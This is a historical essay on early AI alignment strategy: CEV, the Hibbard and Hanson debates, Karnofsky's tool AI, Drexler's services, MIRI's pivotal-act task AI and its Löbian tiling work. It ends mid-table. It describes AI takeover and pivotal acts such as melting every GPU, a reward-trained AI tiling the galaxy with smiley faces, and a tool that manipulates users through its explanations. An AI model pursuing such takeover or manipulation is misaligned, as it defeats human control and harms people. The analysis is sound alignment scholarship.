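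Even a complete list would not have satisfied him, because he expected morality to improve. Many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and an AI that locked in the values of 1800 would have prevented changes that most people now regard as progress. He also denied that programmers had any special right to decide for everyone else. To test this, he imagined programmers from al-Qaeda who were competent enough to build a superintelligence and cautious enough to fear making a mistake. Each side would want the other not to build its present morals into the AI.

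For all these reasons, he specified a process for working out what to do. Even if the programmers were wrong about many moral questions, the process might still reveal their errors.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky begins with an example in which Fred chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. In the paper's terms, his decision is for A but his volition is for B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating a person's volition means working out what they would choose under improved conditions of this sort. Fred lacks only one fact here, and most people would simply say that he wants box B.

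The extrapolation becomes much harder if Fred is a hunter-gatherer and the question is what code a Friendly AI should have. He would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions he has never considered. CEV is what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we ..." and had developed further in each other's company. The wish to be a better person matters if Fred decides to murder a man named Steve. Fred says that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so it is not part of his volition.

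How far the AI should rely on an extrapolation depends on its spread, muddle and distance. Spread is unpredictability in the result; for example, there may be a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred refuses to consider that box A may be empty but would still be indignant to find it empty. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present Fred. The wish for box B is at a short distance, since he would agree to it at once, and the wish to spare Steve is at a medium distance. He would find a wish at a long distance incomprehensible.

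Coherence is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. A firm, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference held by 60%. The AI would act where wishes cohere, and would need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will greatly value cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. Yudkowsky thought this might be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecake but a poor reason to fill their lives with it.

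Within two days he began to doubt these rules, because they might make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt. CEV was only the initial process, and its main job was to find out what humanity would want to replace it with, which might be a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all. If the extrapolation was too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

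### Objections to CEV

Yudkowsky chose to have the AI extrapolate the wishes of all living humans, and left their extrapolated selves to decide whether to include chimpanzees. Some readers wanted the AI to follow each person's volition separately. He replied that a collective process could vote to split into individual ones, but separate individuals could not redesign the rules by which they interact, so any error in those rules would be permanent. An individual process might also deprive a baby of the chance to live a human life, since a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult.

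The collective version allows the majority to do terrible things. Yudkowsky accepted as a real possibility that 80% of people might turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation, and might then deprive the other 20% of any say or permit the torture of newly created minds. A correspondent, Christian Rovner, was uncomfortable with a process that could exert such power over individuals. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could learn about inalienable rights only from the people who believe in them, and that if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong. The remaining safeguard was the Last Judge, who could stop the process but not amend it. This is weak protection, because Yudkowsky also predicted that even a good future would contain things that horrify people alive today, and the judge would have to distinguish that reaction from justified horror.

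Extrapolated wishes may also fail to converge. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, argued that any prediction gives a range of possible futures, and that there may be no single collective volition that holds across all of them. The CEV paper suggests that many disagreements come from factual errors, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have, and that hatreds between groups tend to cancel out while goodwill towards everyone adds up. These points explain how wishes could converge, but they are not evidence that they would. Two people who agree on every fact may still disagree about how much liberty to give up for safety.

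Yudkowsky did not require complete agreement. For emergency measures, it might be enough for the AI to be 99% sure that between 78% and 82% of people would support a proposal. If nothing cohered, the process would stop. That would leave humanity facing the danger that had made the project seem necessary because, as Hibbard pointed out, someone else could still build a superintelligence by another method.

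The most basic difficulty is that extrapolation may not have a definite meaning. The box example works because Fred has a settled aim and lacks one fact. On a moral question, he may have no settled aim. He might reach one view if he studied philosophy before history and another if he studied history first, in which case no fact would settle which view was his volition. The AI could record the difference as spread and decline to act on it, but if most moral questions are like this, it will have little to act on.

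Yudkowsky recognised a related circularity, which is that the AI cannot ask a wiser Fred what wisdom is until it knows what would make Fred wiser. He proposed letting Fred know more and think faster, asking that Fred to define wisdom, and repeating this until the answers stopped changing. He conceded that different starting procedures might lead to different final answers, so the programmers' choice of procedure would still have large consequences. An accurate enough model of a person might also be a person itself, and he had no solution to this beyond hoping that rougher predictions would be enough.

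Hibbard also cited Gödel's incompleteness theorem as an argument against the institute's plan to prove that an AI would keep its goal as the AI changed. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system of sufficient strength contains truths it cannot prove. This does not mean that the stability of a particular AI's goal is one of those truths, though a related theorem did later cause trouble for MIRI's mathematicians.

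### Hibbard's alternative

Hibbard wanted machines to learn their values by reinforcement, adjusting their behaviour to earn rewards and avoid penalties. In a 2001 article that Yudkowsky later quoted, he proposed first training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result of this training into more powerful machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness penalised them. This at least gave the AI values to guide its learning from the start, which Hibbard thought the institute's designs failed to do. By 2005 he regarded CEV as similar to his plan, because any intelligent machine would predict the future effects of its actions. The main difference he saw was that his machine would interact with people continually, while CEV would calculate their collective wish in advance.

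In May 2003 Yudkowsky objected that a drug that made people blissful would satisfy such a machine, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would seem to work until it had the power to replace people. He repeated the argument in a 2006 draft book chapter, using the example of a galaxy full of microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard protested that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than any person, and would certainly not mistake a molecular picture for a human being.

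Yudkowsky answered that the machine could understand everything correctly, including what its designers had meant, and still pursue what its training had taught it to value. It could not make molecular smiley faces during training, so nobody would have had reason to teach it that they did not count. He saw no relevant difference in a 2004 version, in which the machine would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, reinforced by the agreement of the humans it currently recognised. That version does let people correct the machine for longer, but if the machine ever classified smiley faces as human, their agreement would also help train it.

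Hibbard had a good point that pictures earn nothing if the part of the machine that assigns rewards can tell them from people. Neither man had experiments to show whether a learning system would generalise this ability to situations unlike its training. Better recognition does not solve the problem of the drug, however, because drugged people really are happy. The drug is the stronger objection to Hibbard's plan because it shows that happiness is only one of the things people value.

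In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore took a position close to Hibbard's, arguing that the AIs in such disaster stories are logically incoherent and that a real one would probably notice this and modify itself to be more stable. But a machine that was built to value smiles and fills the galaxy with them is acting consistently with its own goals, though against its designers' intentions. It has a reason to resolve that conflict only if it already cares about what they intended, and external reference semantics was meant to make it care.

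Ben Goertzel thought the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hibbard depended largely on how quickly a superintelligence would arrive. If machines improved gradually, it would be more reasonable to rely on government inspectors, as Hibbard did. Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion, and he doubted that officials could tell from a design whether it was safe.

By 2012 the two sides had moved closer. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, discussed the dangers of AI with Hibbard in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012). That September, Hibbard published a note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. According to Hibbard's list of his writings in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, that December the institute awarded him a prize for the best safety paper at that year's conference on artificial general intelligence, and he became a research associate there.

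## Who would build the first superintelligence, and for what

CEV proposed what the first superintelligence should do but left open who would build it. For at least its first decade, the Singularity Institute expected to build the machine itself. In a talk that was online by 2011, Yudkowsky said that someone had to build a Friendly AI and that "'someone' is us." He described his own job as working out how to build one and then building it.

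### A small team with a long lead

Under this plan, a few unusually able researchers would first complete the theory of Friendliness. They would then write a seed AI, which would improve itself until no rival could stop it. It would be a sovereign AI, acting on its own judgement over the whole future, and it could prevent anyone else from building a superintelligence with worse goals. The team had to be quick, because other people were trying to build AI without such a theory, and secretive, because those people might use its results. Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked with the institute, thought a small team had an advantage because it could hold itself to very high standards of proof and abandon any design it could not show to be safe.

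A charity with a handful of staff could hope to beat governments and large companies to superintelligence only if the intelligence explosion was both fast and local, meaning that it happened inside one project that kept the gains to itself. Suppose one team is six months ahead of another. If AI capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower, and a follower with more money may well catch up. If capability doubles every week, the leader is 2²⁶, or about 67 million, times as capable. But the lead is this large only if the follower learns nothing from the leader. If the follower can copy each improvement within two weeks, the leader is only four times as capable.

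### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a research associate at FHI, doubted that the explosion would be local. He and Yudkowsky argued about it on a blog in late 2008, and MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden, very rapid improvement in an AI's abilities.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

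The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team for years, and in 1968 he gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. He never claimed that his team might take over the world, but Hanson thought it had every advantage that UberTool would need. In the early 1970s the team lost most of its funding and broke up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If AI is like this, a small team working in secret would miss out on most of the improvements it needs.

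Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if earlier wins help a competitor win again. It shrinks if competitors share standards or can learn about one another's work. He thought that farming and industry had produced less extreme winners than earlier transitions mainly because information had begun to leak more easily, and he expected this to continue. He still allowed that growth could become very fast, and later in the debate he argued that software copies of human brains could speed up the whole economy enormously.

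Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its inputs. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's team got better tools, but their brains stayed the same. An AI that improves its own design also becomes a better designer, so its next improvement should come sooner.

He then argued that such a process would be unlikely to settle into steady growth, because, as in the earlier example, each doubling of speed would have to take exactly twice as much research as the last.

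The argument is weaker than it looks, because a process can accelerate without limit and still be slow for a long time. If each doubling needs 1.9 times as much research as the last, the first takes twelve months, the next 11.4 and the one after that about 10.8. In theory the series ends in an explosion after twenty years, but the first ten doublings take eight years, so rivals have plenty of time to copy. The argument is also about speed, and gives little reason to think that one project would keep the gains. Yudkowsky's case that one project would keep them depended on an AI's important improvements being few, deep and hard to copy.

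Neither man could test his view in 2008. Hanson's historical cases all involve tools that people used, so they may be poor guides to a tool that can replace its users. Yudkowsky's best precedent, the evolution of the human brain, is only one case, and it involved no designer.

They also differed over what it would mean for one project to win. Hanson at first wrote as if any competitor that dominated the others would be "unfriendly". Yudkowsky objected that he himself used the word to describe an AI's final goals and behaviour, so a mind far more powerful than any other could still be Friendly if it did not kill people or order them about. Hanson changed the sentence, but they also disagreed about what to do. Hanson wanted to prevent anyone from getting so far ahead, while Yudkowsky expected someone to get ahead and wanted to make sure that the AI's goals were good.

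### Karnofsky's tools

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that people had repeatedly asked to assess the institute. He accepted for the sake of argument that the institute could build a superintelligence, but still thought the plan was bad. He also thought that the institute's arguments, if people accepted them, would make an AI catastrophe more likely.

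Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the institute had a formal argument that its AI was Friendly, and that 100 of the most intelligent and relevantly experienced people in the world had checked it. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute then switched the AI on. The programmers might have written down their values incorrectly, or not noticed that the values themselves would lead to catastrophe. Or the AI's model of the world might be wrong in a way that appeared only after the AI had greatly changed its surroundings. By the institute's own reasoning, a small error in any of these could be fatal. Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for his figure. He based it on a general observation that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

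As an alternative he proposed "tool AI", with Google Maps as his model. The program scores many possible routes and displays the best one, and the user may follow it, ask for another or ignore it. Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions:

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Work out which action would do best on some measure, using the data available | The same |
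| Step 2 | Show the user the action, its likely effects and the alternatives | Carry out the action |

Such a tool might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong answer first, but Karnofsky saw no reason for it to deceive anyone, because no part of the program tries to bring about a result in the world. He distinguished it from an "oracle" AI, which people at the institute usually pictured as an agent locked in a box and restricted to answering questions. He also thought that an intelligent enough tool could help people work out how to make a safe agent, which might leave the institute's earlier work on Friendliness with little value.

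Yudkowsky replied that "show the user the plan" is easy to say in English but hard to turn into a safe program. Google Maps can score routes because there is a known way to measure them. A general planner would need to understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions and search through far too many possible plans to examine them all. It would then have to explain the result, which might be a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. If the user asks why it would work, there may be no human who can check the answer, and the user would then have to trust the machine about as much as if it had acted on its own.

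The programmers could require the machine to give explanations that leave the user with accurate beliefs, but the machine would then be choosing its words for their effect on the user. Yudkowsky repeated a reader's example in which someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing and the prediction was accurate.

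This example does not apply to every tool. In Karnofsky's version, the machine chooses the best plan in step 1 and then reports it by a fixed method, so it does not choose the report for its effect on the patient. The dispute therefore depends on whether a fixed method could explain plans that are beyond human understanding. A fixed method can obviously explain a road map, but to explain the protein, the machine would probably have to decide what to leave out and how to present the rest to this particular reader, and those decisions need their own standard. Karnofsky's proposal is therefore most convincing for problems whose answers people can check, and least convincing for those that seem to need a superintelligence.

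Some people had told Karnofsky that programmers in a hurry for power would turn a tool into an agent by replacing step 2 with the agent's version. He answered that programmers that reckless would not use a theory of Friendliness either, since it would slow them down, and that the remedy was security to stop them. His answer deals with people who ignore a known danger, but people may also give a program more freedom gradually because it is convenient. Yudkowsky pointed out that much software already acts without human approval. Cars apply stability control automatically, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds.

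Yudkowsky allowed that a planning tool might turn out to be the best design, but denied that the idea was so obvious that the institute had been negligent in not discussing it. He noted that neither I. J. Good nor the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had proposed it. He also argued that designing such a tool safely would take much the same skills as designing a Friendly agent. One reader thought this missed the point, because Karnofsky wanted the institute to investigate tools and promote them as a safer way to develop AI. Muehlhauser had conceded before publication that the institute had not written a clear answer to the argument about tools. He later added that a self-improving agent running CEV was only one of the approaches the institute's researchers were meant to consider.

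### Many services instead of one mind

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed a related idea at FHI. In a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argued that people could have superhuman AI without building a single mind with its own goals. They would use many separate services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might translate documents and another might design circuits. Another would develop new services when people asked for them, so the collection could eventually do anything a general AI could.

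In Drexler's account, AI can speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself. One system proposes a new design, a second trains it, a third tests it, and people decide what to use. Improvement may be very fast, but it is spread over a whole industry, which is closer to Hanson's view than to Yudkowsky's. People also have more opportunities to inspect the process than they would with Karnofsky's single tool, because they can examine what passes between the systems and have one system check another's work.

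Drexler accepted that someone could still build an agent, and that good AI services would make this easier. He answered that everybody else would have powerful services too, and could use them to prepare. How much this helps depends on whether a collection of services can keep up with a unified agent. A company that has to wait for people to approve each step may lose to one that does not, and long projects such as running a business are hard to divide into bounded tasks. If agents have a large advantage, competition will push people towards them even if services are safer.

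### From a sovereign to a task

MIRI's original mission was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. In early 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser agreed on a new mission, which was to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence had a positive impact. MIRI would do research, raise awareness and give advice, and would build such an intelligence itself only "as necessary". That June, Muehlhauser described the wording as a compromise. He hoped that MIRI would not have to build anything, while Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or an equivalent group, creating the Friendly AI.

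In practice the choice was still remote. According to Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Karnofsky asked that October what each staff member was doing. Yudkowsky said he needed to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps posting the first draft on Facebook. Muehlhauser and two colleagues were handling administration and organising workshops.

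The new wording changed who might build the AI, but not what it was for. That changed with the idea of a task AI, which carries out limited jobs its operators give it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had already drawn roughly this contrast, using the names "sovereign" and "genie", and Yudkowsky began a page on task-directed AI in June 2015 on Arbital, a website for technical explanations. He had in mind using a task AI for a pivotal act, an action that would end the period in which someone could build a catastrophic AI. His examples included running copies of human minds on computers at high speed, so that they could do the remaining research, and preventing hostile superintelligences from coming into existence.

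MIRI set out the full plan in its fundraising and strategy post of November 2017, which reasons backwards from a good future:

1. Humanity needs a long stable period in which to decide what it wants, without making permanent mistakes.
2. To reach that period, someone must first end the present danger from AI.
3. This probably requires new technology, which a task AI could help people develop.
4. The first powerful AI should therefore have only the abilities needed for that work. MIRI called this a "minimal aligned AGI".

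The post says that a suitable project would have to keep its research secret, be committed to the common good and understand how its system works internally. MIRI did not assume that it would run the project. It had also begun a new line of research that year and kept most of it private.

The main reason for the change was that a task AI is easier to get right than a sovereign. It has to be right about only one job, and its operators can stop it afterwards, whereas a sovereign has to be right about everything that matters to people, perhaps forever. As a rough illustration, suppose designers have a 99% chance of getting right each of the 245 human values on Yudkowsky's imaginary list. If the errors are independent and any one of them is fatal, the chance of getting all 245 right is 0.99²⁴⁵, or about 9%, but it rises to about 90% if the task depends on only ten of them. CEV was meant to avoid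 writing such a list, but the procedure it used instead was also hard to get right. The new plan let people put off the question of what humanity wants until they had time to answer it.

Building a task AI instead of a sovereign simplifies alignment less if the pivotal act is itself very difficult. An AI that can invent the necessary technology must be able to plan in an unfamiliar field, acquire resources and foresee obstacles, and those abilities make it dangerous whatever its assigned job. The operators of a task AI also become a danger. As Yudkowsky acknowledged on Arbital, they face temptation for as long as they control it, whereas the people who build a sovereign have special power mainly during its development.

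The task AI also relied on the old assumption of a fast, local intelligence explosion. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, recalled that her colleagues thought its builders would be so far ahead that it could succeed even if it were far less efficient than an unrestricted AI. Without such a lead, a rival's unrestricted system could overtake it before it finished the job. When Taylor once suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, her colleagues told her that a pivotal act had to be much bigger. One possibility they discussed was melting every GPU, the type of chip most AI runs on.

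In the comments on Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), people who were close to MIRI disagree about when its target changed. One remembers a deliberate switch around 2016 but is not confident of the date. Another, who started reading Yudkowsky in about 2011 and moved to the San Francisco area in 2015, remembers thinking mainly about limited AIs, with the sovereign as a test case for thought experiments. The Arbital page shows that Yudkowsky was working on the idea by mid-2015, but not when he gave up the earlier plan. The 2017 post is better evidence of when MIRI officially adopted the new plan.

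Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubts that building the AI itself was ever MIRI's main strategy. In roughly ten years of regular contact, he saw MIRI trying to make technical progress, create a research field and improve the judgement of people who would make important decisions. He thinks planning to take over the world is very different from publishing advice for whoever is going to build such an AI anyway. Dai had first written that MIRI planned for its AI to "take over the world", but he changed the phrase to "world-altering" after this discussion. Habryka's memories of MIRI do not go back to the years when Yudkowsky made his plainest statements, so both accounts may be right about different periods. Dai also suggests that different people at MIRI may have had different plans.

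### Was it a mistake to race?

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and longtime LessWrong contributor, had opposed the plan since 2004, when he suggested that the institute could do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and studying how to increase human intelligence. In 2011 he proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more geniuses, while trying to delay AI until they were old enough to work on it.

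MIRI eventually dropped its plan, largely because alignment proved harder than it had hoped. Dai argued in 2025 that the plan was bad even if alignment had been easy, and that people could have known this at the time. A small team would have built its own controversial theory of ethics into a machine that affected everyone, and in the process a few people would have held the power to change or destroy the world. Most of humanity would not have agreed to this.

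His best argument was that a small team working hurriedly and in secret could never be justifiably sure it had found every serious flaw in its design. If the team recognised this, it would refuse to switch the machine on and the project would be pointless; otherwise, it would be reckless. Dai compared the problem to cryptography, where researchers have found flaws in systems years after publishing proofs of their security, even though a whole research community could check those proofs and cryptography is a much simpler subject. Karnofsky had quoted an earlier version of Dai's comparison in 2012, and thought it understated the danger.

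One commenter replied that experts can sometimes know that a system is secure, at least against certain kinds of attack, even though many amateurs are wrongly confident. If a team really had a solution and had checked it repeatedly, he would want it to go ahead. Dai said he would be more comfortable if thousands of leading researchers had examined the solution over years or decades, which the plan's speed and secrecy ruled out. His dilemma leaves out the possibility that a team might decide not to launch and still have produced theory that others can use. Shulman's prediction that a careful team would stop if it could not prove its design safe is some evidence that the institute's supporters had thought about this. But others could use the theory only if the team gave up its secrecy and let them read it.

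Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who described his reply as partly devil's advocacy, thought Dai was comparing the plan with an ideal, when even a bad plan might be better than the available alternatives. He argued that somebody would eventually build superintelligence, and that an international project would also have to choose a theory of ethics, and would also overlook hidden problems and put great power in a few hands. He was sceptical of Dai's alternative too, because most existing geniuses do not work on AI safety and more of them would probably also speed up dangerous research. This is a serious objection to producing more geniuses, but a weaker one to the other half of Dai's proposal, delaying AI in the meantime.

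Dai's fifth charge is that the plan encouraged others to join the race. His evidence is that Shane Legg first came across the idea of general AI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and that Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Byrnes answered that Yudkowsky could have given talks and made introductions even if MIRI had not been trying to build an AI, and guessed that Demis Hassabis never regarded MIRI as a competitor. On this evidence, MIRI's publicity probably did more to start the race than its plan to build an AI did. Dai himself had recommended more publicity in 2004, though about the dangers.

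Habryka came to think that this had been a real strategic debate and that enhancing human intelligence now looks like a much better bet. He also thought Yudkowsky was less dogmatic than Dai suggests. Yudkowsky wrote in a 2008 paper that he was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancing people, and that he might change jobs if someone found a good way to enhance them.

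Yudkowsky now opposes the race as well. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Soares, argues that even well-meaning people should not try to build superintelligence first, because nobody, whatever their intentions, knows how to make an AI do what its builders intend. Dai agrees but thinks it unwise to rest the whole case on technical difficulty. He expects that argument to lose much of its force if a company claims to have solved alignment, while his objections about secrecy, consent and power will still apply.

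## MIRI's mathematics of idealised agents

In early 2013 MIRI gave up most of its public outreach and made mathematics its main work. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, its leaders had decided they had done enough outreach to turn to research. MIRI had recently moved its training in reasoning to a separate charity, the Center for Applied Rationality, and Singularity University had acquired the Singularity Summit. Over the next five years MIRI's researchers tried to work out how an ideal agent would reason, decide and change itself.

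### Why mathematics

In an April strategy post, MIRI (2013) doubted that more publicity would achieve much. By then, FHI and a new centre at Cambridge, both backed by prestigious universities, were also publicising the subject. A year later, in *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI was more confident about doing less outreach and planned to cut it further.

The 2013 post divides the open problems of Friendly AI into "philosophy problems" and "math problems". Philosophy problems, such as how to extrapolate human values, are too confusing to state precisely, while math problems can be stated precisely even if nobody can solve them yet. MIRI hoped to eventually turn every philosophy problem into a math problem, as Claude Shannon had done for information and Andrey Kolmogorov for complexity.

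MIRI had practical reasons for starting with mathematics. Very few people could do useful philosophical or strategic research on AI risk, and they were hard to hire. A mathematician with the right background could quickly understand a well-stated problem and might enjoy it without caring about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, commented on a draft of one result within hours of MIRI posting it. A small workshop cost only about $5,000, so MIRI could try out different groups of people before hiring anyone. That October, in the conversation published by Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky described the strategy as finding people who could map all the unsolved theoretical problems, and enough money to fund them.

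These are good reasons for a small charity to expect progress in mathematics, but they do not show that alignment most needed mathematics. CEV, the institute's own proposal for what a Friendly AI should do, was philosophical rather than mathematical. MIRI therefore needed a separate argument that theorems about ideal agents would help people build safe machines.

### A computer the size of Jupiter

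Soares and Fallenstein made that argument in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), MIRI's first full technical agenda. The title dates from 2016, according to a later note in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). They thought that testing alone could not establish that a superintelligence was safe. Their example was a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this if the simulation left out radio waves.

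Anyone relying on such a search therefore needs to understand what problem it is meant to solve and why the search should solve it. Nobody had a smarter-than-human system to examine, so Soares and Fallenstein started with the problem. They chose questions that people could make progress on immediately, that ordinary AI research was neglecting, that mattered for aligned systems in particular, and that nobody could safely leave to an AI. Most were about how to make an agent reliably pursue any goal. Others were about how to specify good goals and how to keep an agent open to correction and shutdown.

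In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Soares wrote that MIRI found such questions by asking what its researchers would still be unable to do if the task were far easier. Suppose someone has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants it to make as much diamond as possible. If the goal were instead a high score from an indestructible box, a programmer could solve the problem by brute force. The agent would consider every program up to some length that might be producing the scores, and discard those that did not fit what it had seen. It would weight the rest by simplicity, use them to predict which actions would score highest, and take those actions. AIXI, an idealised agent designed by Marcus Hutter, works roughly this way.

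Diamond is harder because it is part of the world, and the program has to identify it in its own model. AIXI's hypotheses predict what the agent will observe, but they do not specify which of their parts represent carbon atoms. The goal would also have to still apply when the model changes, for instance when the program discovers that atoms consist of smaller particles. Nobody knew how to write such a program even with unlimited computing power, which suggested to Soares that researchers were missing some basic concepts.

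MIRI's method was to turn a confusing question into a formal problem, solve it assuming unlimited computing power, and then look for a practical approximation. Soares and Fallenstein compared this with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Shannon described a program that could play perfectly if it had time to search the tree of all possible games. No practical program searches the whole tree, but chess programmers still used Shannon's idea.

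The comparison also suggests that a theory of ideal agents could arrive in time and its approximations still come too late. By Soares's count, 46 years passed between Shannon's paper and Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that in many fields the application came before the theory. A reader commenting on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a LessWrong post, doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed, and thought safety and capability would have to develop together. The agenda's answer was that mistakes with a superintelligence could be catastrophic, which makes early theory more valuable but no easier to produce.

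### Why a machine cannot vouch for its successor

In 2001 Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to judge each change to its own code by whether it served the AI's goals. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), he and Marcello Herreshoff found an obstacle to this. An agent "tiles" if it is willing to build a successor like itself, which is willing to build another, like identical tiles covering a floor. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, for an agent to trust its successor in this setting means being able to prove that the successor's conclusions will be true.

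Imagine a machine called Parent that runs a greenhouse, with the goal G that the plants survive. Parent reasons in a formal system T, which includes ordinary arithmetic, and takes an action only if T proves that the action leads to G. It is considering handing the greenhouse over to Child, a more capable machine that follows the same rule and uses the same system. Parent cannot work out in advance everything that Child will do, because then Child would not be more intelligent. It has to argue from Child's rule:

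1. If Child takes an action, T proves that the action leads to G.
2. Whatever T proves about such actions is true.
3. So any action Child takes will lead to G.

Parent also reasons in T, so T has to prove line 2 about itself. Let □φ mean "T proves φ". Then T must prove □φ → φ for every sentence φ of the form "this action leads to G". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. T can therefore prove □φ → φ only for sentences it can already prove, which means Parent cannot approve Child without checking for itself every action that Child might take.

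The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referring sentence ψ, which amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Kurt Gödel had shown how to construct such sentences. The proof also relies on three properties of T. First, if T proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable in T. Second, T can chain proofs together, so □(α → β) and □α give □β. Third, T proves □ψ → □□ψ.

1. By the construction of ψ, T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).
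2. Since T proves this, it also proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
3. Since □ψ implies □□ψ, T proves □ψ → □φ.
4. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Together with line 3, this lets T prove □ψ → φ.
5. By line 1, □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
6. T therefore proves □ψ, and by line 4 it proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", the theorem shows that a system that could prove that all its own proofs are sound would also prove that 0 = 1. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so Parent could then prove that any action would keep the plants alive, including pouring petrol on them.

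One way round the obstacle is to give Parent a stronger system than Child. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A machine using T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, but after ten generations the machine uses plain T and cannot approve a successor that also uses T. Each generation also trusts less mathematics than the last, although it is supposed to be more capable.

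Herreshoff and Benya Fallenstein found endless sequences of systems in which each one justifies trust in the next, but these allow a different failure, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose a machine has to press a button once, at any time. It proves that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it leaves the job to the successor. Each successor reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses the button.

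Another of the 2013 fixes uses the symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. The machine aims to keep the plants alive for κ more steps, and needs its successor to keep them alive for only κ − 1. Every generation can use the same formal system, and no generation can put a job off forever because the countdown has to end. However, the machine pursues its goal only for a finite period of unknown length, and Fallenstein showed that one version of this fix still loses mathematical strength.

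MIRI's researchers also tried replacing proof with probability. At a four-person workshop in November 2012, they developed a logic that can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, accurate to within any margin of error above zero. This was the work that attracted Gowers's attention. The logic avoids the limit set by Alfred Tarski's theorem that a consistent system cannot exactly define truth for its own sentences. But Soares and Fallenstein reported in 2014 that many of the old obstacles returned in the early probabilistic logics.

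MIRI's agenda included the question of how an agent could be highly confident in agents that reason much as it does, without running into paradox. The work on tiling made this question precise and ruled out the obvious answer, but did not find a complete one. The problem matters most for an AI that rewrites its own methods of reasoning indefinitely. A task AI might avoid it if its designers fixed those methods in advance.

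### Programs that cooperate by reading each other

The agenda's section on decision theory asks what it means for an action to be the best one available. A machine running a fixed program will take exactly one action, but to choose it, the machine has to consider what would happen if it took the others. Soares and Fallenstein show why this is difficult with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate. In this version, higher numbers are better, and the first number is A's payoff:

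| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
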